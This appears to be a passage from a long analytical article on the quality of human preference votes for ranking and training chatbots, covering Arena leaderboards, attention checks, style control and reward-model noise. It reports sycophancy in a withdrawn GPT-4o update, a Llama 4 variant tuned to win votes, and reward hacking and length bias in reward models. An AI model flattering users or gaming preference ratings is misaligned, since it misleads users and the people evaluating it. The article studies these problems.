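|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50% (here, a rate of 70% becomes 68%), which narrows the gaps between models without changing their expected order. The moves in the table are therefore mostly chance. Llama 2 13B, for example, first fell two places and then, with more random votes, rose to five places above its original rank. The three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the records, so each one's rank is based on relatively few votes. Rankings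 from a larger dataset would be steadier. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the real share of apathetic voters, so the 10% is an assumption.

Manipulation is worse than careless voting because it biases the results in one direction. When 10% of the votes went to a target model regardless of quality, Llama 2 7B rose from 21st to 17th place and Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th. If a model would otherwise win half its comparisons, adding one dishonest vote for every nine honest ones raises its win rate to 55%, and collecting more votes doesn't remove this bias if the dishonest share stays the same. A smaller share may be enough to change the ranking near the top of the table. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the leading ranks. A reward model trained on such votes would also learn to favour the target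 model's writing style.

Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes, by contrast, aren't noise. If visitors split evenly between two models' answers on many ordinary questions, that is evidence that the models are about equally good at them. An even split can also help train a reward model, which learns from it to give both responses the same score. The votes become a problem for a leaderboard when such questions dominate it and hide the subjects on which the models differ.

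The researchers also tested how much careful people agree on open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They recruited four computer science undergraduates keenly interested in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged responses from four models separately on thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style.

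Kappa averaged about 0.06 across the 20 combinations of model pair and quality, ranging from −0.12 to 0.27. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agreement was very low regardless of how much the two models differed in ability. The difference in ability may have mattered slightly, since kappa averaged 0.10 for GPT-3.5 against the much stronger GPT-4o and 0.01 for Llama 3 70B against GPT-4o, but even 0.10 is poor agreement.

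Unlike Arena's visitors, the students didn't choose an overall winner. The researchers expected that task to be even less well defined, and cited earlier studies that found low agreement on it. But people who disagree about which essay is better organized may still agree about which they prefer overall, so the study doesn't show how often careful visitors would cast the same vote.

### Why low agreement doesn't identify a careless ranker

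At a kappa of 0.06, two careful people agree on 53% of balanced two-way choices, while someone who clicks at random agrees with them on 50%. A developer would need about 1,100 comparisons from one person to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors). The median ranker made 19 in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. On questions where careful people agree 80% of the time, 11 comparisons would be enough.

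Filters based on agreement, like reliability weights, penalize a ranker with unusual tastes more than one who clicks at random. In a mostly secular crowd, someone who always chooses the religious message of condolence agrees with the others less often than a random clicker does, so the filter removes this person first.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how users rank models overall. Users tend to agree more about which models are better than about individual responses, so a user whose ranking of models looks random may not be paying attention. This would work for heavy users, but Arena's early visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is too few to rank the models.

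### Attention tests and practice items

A more direct approach is to give rankers some comparisons with a known answer. In Community Alignment, everyone first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of all training tasks were attention tests. In one test, the user asks for an essay for a school science project. One response is an essay, and the other three are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They also divided people into groups of 500 and let a group start the real work only if it passed at least 85% of its tests.

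These limits were less strict than they seem. Suppose a fifth of a group clicks at random and the rest pass every test. Random clickers pass a quarter of the tests, since each has four options, so the group passes 85% of its tests and may proceed. The rule for individuals would also have caught few random clickers. If each of the ten tasks had a 9.4% chance of being a test, 37% of people would have seen no test at all, and only about 15% of random clickers would have failed at least two.

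Attention tests were only one part of the process. A group could also proceed only if auditors rated at least 85% of its sampled written reasons as medium or high quality. In the main phase, people had to give reasons for 28% of their choices. The project removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks. They made up 9% or 10% of all participants, depending on whether the published total of 3,603 includes them. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of these removals were due to attention tests.

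A simple attention test shows whether someone looked at the responses. A person who reads only the first line of each will pass, and can then rank real responses the same way. Harder practice items can test more, for example by pairing two equally fluent explanations of division by zero, one of which contains a false step. Practice items also let the project explain the right answer before the ranker's votes count.

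Such a test needs enough items to be fair. With ten two-choice items and a pass mark of seven, someone clicking at random passes 17% of the time, and a careful person who gets 85% of such items right fails 5% of the time. With 20 items and a pass mark of 14, these rates drop to 6% and 2%. A 20-item test is a reasonable start to a long job for a paid worker, but a visitor to Arena who wants help with a spreadsheet would probably leave rather than take it.

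The known answers must also be correct for everyone. If a practice item accepts only 1957 as the year of Malaysia's independence, a ranker from Sabah who chose 1963 would fail it, even though they may have thought harder about the question than the person who wrote the test.

### Reasons, duplicates and patterns of clicking

Zhao and colleagues recommend asking for a short reason with each vote, because it may prompt indifferent users to think or abstain, and because poor reasons help identify poor votes. In Community Alignment, auditors looked for text that people had copied from one answer to the next or apparently produced with an AI tool. Such suspicions are hard to confirm, and the check probably catches some people who used software only to write in English, which the project required.

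Duplicate items test whether a person makes the same choice when the same pair comes up again. Someone who clicks at random repeats a two-way choice half the time, so a project needs several duplicates per person. If the second showing swaps the two sides, a person who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time. Duplicates won't expose someone who consistently applies a bad rule, such as always choosing the response with the most bullet points. A ranker may also pass the test by remembering the earlier choice.

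A project can also look for side-clicking in the votes it already has, if it placed the responses at random and recorded which was on the left. Xu and colleagues applied their 2016 method to four real datasets, none of them about chatbots. In one, 94 volunteers judged which of two photographed people was older, and the method flagged 17 of the volunteers. In another, 340 people compared universities, and the method flagged 36, including one who had clicked left 148 times and never right. When the researchers corrected the age rankings for side-clicking, the order of closely matched faces became more accurate.

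A simple limit on the share of left clicks doesn't work for short records. An honest ranker has a 1 in 64 chance of finding the better item on the left six times in a row, so this will happen to a few people in any large crowd. In a study of which texts were harder to read, two people each clicked left six times out of six. The method flagged only the person whose choices matched the crowd's overall ranking in three cases. The other person's choices matched it in five.

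This is sensible, but it again judges honesty by agreement with the crowd, which is risky for anyone with unusual tastes. False alarms are also likely, since the list for the university survey includes someone who had voted only once.

Sometimes the website's design causes bad votes. In a study of image quality, everyone who had clicked on only one side had chosen the left. Xu and colleagues found that the site selected the left button by default, and removing that default would have saved more data than any statistical correction.

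Arena compares each user's votes with historical ones. Suppose visitors have preferred model A to model B 70% of the time. A user with the same preferences would pick B ten times in a row by chance about six times in a million. The probability of three votes in a row for B is 2.7%, so flagging users after three such votes would produce more than 2,000 false alarms among 90,000 users. The check can therefore find only people who vote a lot. It can also flag honest users with unusual needs, such as someone who writes only in Catalan and finds that B handles it better. In 2024, Arena's filters also included bot detection and a daily limit on votes. According to Zhao and colleagues, the filters are better at keeping out automated votes than at separating careful visitors from careless ones.

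### Whom the checks may wrongly exclude

Zhang and colleagues report that people over 55 had serious difficulty with Community Alignment's software and needed help by video call. Many finished late or not at all. The instructions warn that there are two scroll bars on a page, and someone who struggles to find the second may fail an attention test despite reading everything they could see. The paper doesn't break down the 350 removals by age, language or education, so readers can't check whether this happened.

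Even a moderate difference in failure rates changes the mix of rankers who remain. Suppose older people make up 20% of the rankers and are just as careful as the others, but 20% of them fail the checks because of the software or the language, compared with 5% of everyone else. Removing those who fail lowers older people's share to 17%. The drop is small, but older people are already hard to recruit. In Community Alignment's Indian sample, only 4% of the rankers were 55 or older.

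A project could limit the damage by publishing the failure rate for each group and keeping the removed rankers' votes in a separate file. Other researchers could then test whether the removals changed any results. If older people fail a question with a known answer twice as often as younger people, it would also be worth asking a few of the older people why they chose as they did.

### A first place that depended on two votes

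In 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first on Arena. Their method can miss fragile rankings, but the ones it reports are real, because the researchers recalculate all the scores to confirm each change.

Two versions of GPT-4, from late 2023 and early 2024, held the top two places. In each of the two votes, the second-placed version had lost to a far weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing both votes moves the second-placed version into first place. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them a very low probability. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated both votes atypical. The votes may have been careless, or the voters may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer.

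The researchers ran the same test on other data:

| Data | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors' votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, visitors' votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

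The basketball data contain no careless votes, because the score decides each game, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 are enough to change the top team. When the top two are close, a few results can change which one ranks first, however good the data are. Huang and colleagues find that sensitivity depends on the gap between the ranking scores.

One proposed explanation for MT-bench's greater robustness is its expert judges and carefully written questions. The questions may well matter, but the experts probably matter less, because with an AI judge MT-bench was still robust and Arena was still fragile. MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves wider gaps between their scores than in a ranking of dozens.

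A change at the top of the ranking matters very little to a developer who wants to train on the votes. If two models would split their comparisons 50.1% to 49.9%, their scores differ by 0.004. A couple of votes can change that difference to −0.004 and reverse the ranks, but the two numbers are practically equivalent estimates of quality. A reward model learns from the responses in all 57,477 records, not from the ranks, and adding or removing two records would make no noticeable difference.

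Conversely, a stable ranking can rest on poor votes. If every visitor preferred confident answers to correct ones, the most confident model would lead by a wide margin, and removing a few votes would not change that. Vote removal is therefore a good test to run before announcing a new top model, but a poor way to choose training data.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are. The same formula could then give confident votes more weight, which would help with close calls, provided people know when they are unsure.

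### Answers without a settled preference

All of these checks assume that a careful ranker has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue for questions of value. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same question months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option changes survey results considerably.

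The researchers distinguish four things that a recorded answer may contain. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view on the matter. A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording or a different day may produce another answer. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example from confusing instructions. Only a genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings. They propose four tests:

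| Test | What the project does | What an inconsistent answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shows the same item in a later session | No real opinion |
| Wording | Asks the same thing in different words | An opinion formed on the spot |
| Order | Changes the order of the responses | Too little effort |
| Related items | Asks about the same value in several prompts | No stable position on that value |

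None of these tests detects rankers who understand the question differently. If one ranker takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still vote consistently. Identifying such differences requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to each item.

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, because participants sometimes typed the same prompt more than once and received the same response from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's two scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to artifacts and one to a genuine preference that was still forming. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person's score for a neutral answer about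 whether Kanye West is a good role model fell from 87 to 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

These shares describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings were given without an opinion. In a larger set of very similar prompts and responses, ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). The paper emphasizes that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be true only if a minority of consistent people supplied most of the pairs. The average difference of 23.7 points is harder to reconcile with the 20% figure. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 on average, far more than the 35 points in the 44 identical cases.

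PRISM's design may also explain some of the changes without carelessness or dishonesty. Participants rated responses side by side, so the same greeting may have received a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a broken one. A developer who turns the ratings into preference pairs uses only the order within each set. If someone gives two greetings 10 and 5 on Monday and 100 and 95 on Friday, each rating rises by 90 points but the preference pair is the same. The finding therefore casts more doubt on ratings than on rankings.

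In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. For three pairs of requests that were worded differently but that the researchers judged to have the same meaning, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that mentioned maximizing power output. This person may have taken the second request for an ordinary engineering question. If so, they misread the request rather than lacked an opinion, but their rating would still put a wrong label in the data.

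Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, the obvious alternative explanation, doesn't account for the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They also find that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits barely predict who will be inconsistent. Their argument is only partly convincing, since a person can pass an attention check and still rate the next item in two seconds. But the findings do suggest that a project can't solve the problem by screening out a particular kind of person.

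They also found that inconsistent participants rated content as less harmful, which is why removing them changed so many majority verdicts. Part of this link may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The strictest raters will therefore look the most reliable, and a developer who filtered on consistency would select for strictness without knowing it. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

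An answer that changes can still be useful for training. A person who chooses response A three times out of four has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the answer varies because the person weighs real considerations differently. They object to treating such variation like answers from people with no preference, or like variation that depends on the prompt's wording or the order of responses on the screen, which a reward model should not learn.

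Full testing would be expensive, but the researchers think that even a small set of repeated items would help. Repeating 5% of the comparisons in Community Alignment would have produced about 11,700 repeats, enough to estimate how often people change their minds to within a percentage point. But the median ranker would have seen only about three repeats, too few to judge whether that person's preferences are stable.

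## Preferences for length, formatting and flattery

A ranker who reads carefully and answers honestly can still teach an assistant the wrong thing, because a reward model learns from whatever the preferred responses have in common. OpenAssistant told rankers not to order replies by length, and asked writers in its guidelines to be concise. But the form on which volunteers wrote those replies had a progress bar under the text box "to incentivize longer messages", according to Köpf and colleagues.

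The ranking rule and the progress bar belonged to different tasks, so the data could favour length even if volunteers followed the rule perfectly. Suppose half the replies come from careful writers, who are accurate 80% of the time and fill the bar 70% of the time. The other half come from hurried writers, for whom the figures are 50% and 30%. Long replies, meaning those that fill the bar, are then accurate 71% of the time, and short ones 59%. If rankers look only at accuracy, the long reply still wins 63% of the comparisons in which a long and a short reply differ in accuracy. A reward model can measure length much more easily than check facts, so it may learn to give padding a high score.

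In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn that models trained on open preference datasets can learn to prefer longer but unhelpful responses. They blame datasets that don't specify what makes one response more helpful than another. Their own dataset labels several aspects of helpfulness separately.

### How Arena holds style fixed

Arena's visitors have no rule about length, so their votes may reward it directly. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

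$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k^A - f_k^B}{f_k^A + f_k^B}\right)$$

Here β is a model's score and *f_k* is the amount of style feature *k* in a response. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The coefficient γ_k measures how strongly a difference in feature *k* is associated with winning. The software estimates the βs and γs together from the votes, then ranks the models by β alone.

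Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalizing, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The formula works less well for rare features, since comparing one bold phrase with none gives the same value as comparing forty with none.

Length has by far the largest coefficient:

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025, also controlling for tone |
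|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.014 |

In July 2025, LMArena found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time.

For example, suppose model A typically writes 600 tokens where model B writes 200, and A wins 60% of their comparisons. The proportional difference in length is 400/800 = 0.5. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, and that is 0.25 (an invented figure), then *z* is 2 and length contributes 2 × 0.238 = 0.48. A's win rate corresponds to a total gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41. Subtracting the contribution of length leaves β_A − β_B = −0.07, so B ranks above A in the corrected table, and A would be expected to win 48% of comparisons at equal length.

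If model A always writes three times as much as model B, votes between them can't be used to estimate the length coefficient, because A's quality and A's length would explain the results equally well. The estimate has to come from comparisons where the usual difference in length shrinks or reverses, and from other pairs of models.

Correcting model scores for style requires the winner, both models' names and the style counts for each response. LMArena's 2025 release includes token and formatting counts, and other features can be counted from the full conversations. OpenAssistant's files also contain the full text, but most replies were written by individual volunteers and ranked against only one or two others, so there are no model scores to correct.

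### What the correction did to the ranking

The 2024 analysis moved several models a long way. All of them are now obsolete, but they show how much depends on the choice of features:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

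Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus by eight places, and controlling for length alone raised it by two. The formatting coefficients are tiny when the regression also includes length, but when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. This is presumably because responses with lists also tend to be long, so the formatting coefficients included some of the effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and a developer who controlled for different features would publish a different ranking.

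Style control also assumes that one set of coefficients fits every kind of question. Visitors may welcome length in a tutorial but dislike it in a birthday message. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects for models that search the web, so in August 2025 the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied those effects.

### Tone and emojis

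In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and LMArena added these labels and the number of emojis to the regression.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
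| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Warm responses did better than neutral ones, though the coefficients are small compared with length's coefficient of 0.238. Emojis had almost no effect of their own. Models known for an expressive style, such as xAI's Grok 3, fell in the corrected ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

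The effect looks larger in the raw results, where very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these win rates don't account for which models wrote the responses. If newer models are both better and more cheerful, as LMArena's remark about their growing expressiveness suggests, some of the advantage of positive responses is due to the models' ability.

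Very negative responses also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that this happens when visitors ask for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those cases, a harsh tone is part of doing the task well, but a correction for tone would treat it as unrelated to quality.

LMArena's examples show how tone can be confused with accuracy. The example of a negative response lectures the user about the wording of a riddle and concludes that Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each, has seven sisters. The correct answer is one. The example of a very negative response correctly tells a user that nobody transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors who voted against the first response may have objected to the arithmetic, but the regression can attribute their votes to the response's tone.

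### Can a regression tell style from quality?

Formatting and length can improve a reply. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and an explanation of division by zero may need three paragraphs. OpenAssistant instructed rankers to penalize replies that were hard to read because they lacked formatting. Removing the effect of formatting from that dataset would therefore remove part of what the project defined as quality.

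The difficulty is easy to state in the terms of the formula. Suppose visitors reward length for its own sake with strength *b*, and longer responses also contain more real help, which visitors reward with strength *c*. Their votes then follow

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + (b + c)\,z\big)$$

The regression can estimate only the sum, *b* + *c*. A coefficient of 0.238 could be all bias, all usefulness or any mixture, and more votes would make the estimate of the sum more precise without separating the two. Style control gives the right ranking if the coefficient is all bias, but penalizes models for being helpful if it is all usefulness.

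LMSYS raised this objection itself. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes a response both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, but the 2025 analysis of tone was still observational.

The same technique is more reliable when a feature can't affect quality. In May 2026, Arena found that visitors favoured the response on the left in comparisons that it had inserted into ordinary chats, and added a term to account for the effect. If the site places models at random, responses on the left are no better on average, so the whole coefficient is bias. At the same time, Arena added a term for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. This term is harder to interpret because it may also include a real preference for the company's style.

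In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. It argued that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" but that style that hides errors is a greater concern. Arena's software extracts factual claims from a sample of responses, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, these comparisons have a weight of 25% in the combined score, and visitors' votes have a weight of 75%.

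Arena had by then labelled more than two million claims. Models' accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation with their human preference scores, and Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". This is a strong reason not to treat votes as a measure of truth. But the correlation is between scores for whole models, so it doesn't show how often visitors chose a false response over a true one.

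Averaging also solves only part of the length problem. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true and models made about five claims per response. If errors are independent, a response with five claims has a 50% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a response with ten has a 75% chance. Both have the same average accuracy, so the factual comparison would typically come out close to even, although the longer response contains twice as many errors on average.

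### Experiments that change one feature

Researchers can also test a feature's effect by varying it deliberately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of generated responses and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted people's judgments of errors, so asking rankers to flag mistakes separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Overall preference scores captured many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models disproportionately more assertive.

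In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji varied accuracy instead, giving crowdworkers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A wrong date is harder to notice than a spelling mistake because judges have to know or look up the right one, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they care more about grammar than truth.

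*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length. It started with responses built to be excellent, good or intermediate. The excellent ones were the longest on average in all 30 tasks, so people could have preferred them for their length. The study therefore generated new versions with the length difference reversed, and asked people to judge the new versions of pairs they had already judged. In a simple model, the original preference is *Q* + *L*, where *L* is the part associated with length and *Q* is everything else. Reversing the lengths gives *Q* − *L*. If the better response led by 30 points before the reversal and 10 after (invented numbers), *Q* would be 20 and *L* would be 10.

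This is better evidence than a regression on existing votes because the same people judged both versions. But the researchers don't claim to have measured length bias. A longer response may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting one to hit a word count may make it better or worse in other ways, so *L* still reflects both bias and usefulness.

They also found signs that people's preferences depend more on which response is longer than on how much longer it is. If that holds for Arena's visitors, style control corrects too little when the lengths are close and too much when they are far apart, because its correction grows with the proportional difference in length.

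*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests models trained on preferences by comparing two rewrites of the same response. A language model first rewrites the response to be vaguer, touching on many points without explaining any of them. It then rewrites the vague version to be more concrete, at roughly the same length. This is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both versions have been rewritten by the model and neither has an advantage in length. Their content still differs, which is unavoidable when testing for vagueness.

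Formatting should be easier to isolate, because the words can stay the same. A site could show one group of visitors a response as plain paragraphs and another group the same text with headers and bold phrases, against the same competitor. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. The site could also ask both groups a question that the response answers, to test whether the formatting helped them understand it. If the formatted version won more votes but its readers understood no more, there would be a good case for removing its advantage.

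### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Flattery is harder to correct than length because it can't be measured with a simple count, and the person judging the response is the one being flattered. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

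The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A small change in the signals' weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank response 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' feedback scores the flattering one 1 point higher. With 30% of the weight on feedback, the frank response scores 0.05 points higher overall. With 40%, the flattering one scores 0.1 points higher, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely in each round of training.

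A thumbs-up also contains less information than a ranking. The user has normally seen only one response, so the click doesn't show whether they would have preferred a franker one. They also click before acting on the advice. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for flattery and based its decision on the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences. A model that has learned to please people should do well on such a trial, so the good result was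 weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

The thumbs-up data was probably not the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without the feedback signal, which would be needed to measure how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

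OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. Rankers who read other people's conversations might also help. Someone who reads a response praising a stranger's plan to quit their job has less reason to enjoy the praise, but also knows less about what the stranger needs.

### The Llama 4 version that visitors preferred

The same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version for download, and users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version.

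In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. The name on Arena included the word "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customized models.

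The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's responses in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more formatted, and often contained emojis. When LMArena controlled for style and tone, the model fell in the ranking. Emojis had almost no estimated effect in the regression, so to the extent that style explains the model's success, length and a warm tone are more likely reasons.

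The public version ranked 32nd, according to the software engineer Goedecke. Goedecke concludes that people may "genuinely prefer slop" when they judge responses to casual questions, but not when they need to debug code. The 30-place drop doesn't measure the effect of style, because the two versions may also have differed in accuracy or in how well they followed instructions. The visitors voted honestly in both cases, but it was a mistake to treat their preference for one model's chat responses as a measure of another model's ability.

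Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes come from anonymous testing before release, and it removes the mark once enough people have voted on the public version.

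## How data quality changes the trained model

Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, but careless clicking flips 20% of the votes. The preferred response keeps 80% of its votes and gains 20% of the other's, so its recorded win rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores falls from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(68/32) = 0.75.

If *p* is the true share, ε the share of flipped votes and *q* the recorded share, then

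$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Evenly spread flips reverse a result only if they affect more than half the votes. But when a fraction ε of the votes is flipped, the reward model needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many votes to learn the right order, or 2.8 times as many when ε is 20%.

With the smaller gap, the assistant favors the better response less strongly. When β = 1 in the formula for the ideal assistant, a gap of 1.39 quadruples the odds of the better response relative to the other one, while a gap of 0.75 only about doubles them. A developer could compensate by lowering β to 0.54, but no single value of β corrects every gap, because flips shrink the largest gaps by the greatest proportion. A response that truly wins 99% of the time has a gap of 4.6, but with 20% of votes flipped, it appears to win 79% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.35. The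 response that nearly everybody rejects then appears to be preferred by about a fifth of people.

Errors that cluster on hard prompts do more damage. In this example people would still prefer the better response 80% of the time on careful reading, and the overall flip rate is still 20%:

| Prompts | Share of comparisons | Votes flipped | Apparent win rate | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 5% | 77% | 1.21 |
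| Hard | 25% | 65% | 41% | −0.36 |
| All | 100% | 20% | 68% | |

The overall win rate is still 68%, but the reward model now learns the wrong order on hard prompts. The errors must have a shared cause, because carelessness alone can't flip 65% of votes. For example, most rankers might miss a false step in a fluent proof about division by zero.

### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers usually test how well a reward model tolerates noise by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and says it represents noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations. Random swaps imitate careless clicks fairly well but subjective disagreement poorly, because disagreement varies with the person and the subject. These tests therefore probably overstate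 how robust reward models are to the noise in real votes.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset also known as HH. As more labels were swapped, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily, but a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, still ordered more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop few quality audits would catch. A developer who checks only accuracy can therefore miss a lot of noise.

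When 50% of the labels were swapped, they contained no information, and accuracy fell to chance. The model's scores still rose with response length, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. Half-swapped labels can't teach a preference for length, so it must have come from the model's starting point or the training procedure. If so, noise weakens what the rankers meant to teach and increases the influence of whatever the model already tended to reward.

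*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) added noise by replacing labels with random ones instead of swapping them. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% with 25% noise and 75.7% with 50% noise, still far above chance. A random label points to the right response about half the time, so 50% noise in this experiment is closer to 25% swaps. The two papers therefore roughly agree, although this one appears to show much greater robustness. Systematic shifts in the labels had little effect (accuracy was 80.8% to 84.6%), presumably because they changed how strong a preference looked more often than which response won. That result doesn't extend to biases that change the winner, such as a preference for longer responses.

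A reward model's test accuracy is also an unreliable predictor of the assistant's quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used judgments about which of two preferences was stronger to set training margins, then flipped some of those judgments. When half were flipped, one version of the method became slightly more accurate on test pairs, but its responses won fewer comparisons. The paper's explanation is that the noise reduced overfitting on weak preferences.

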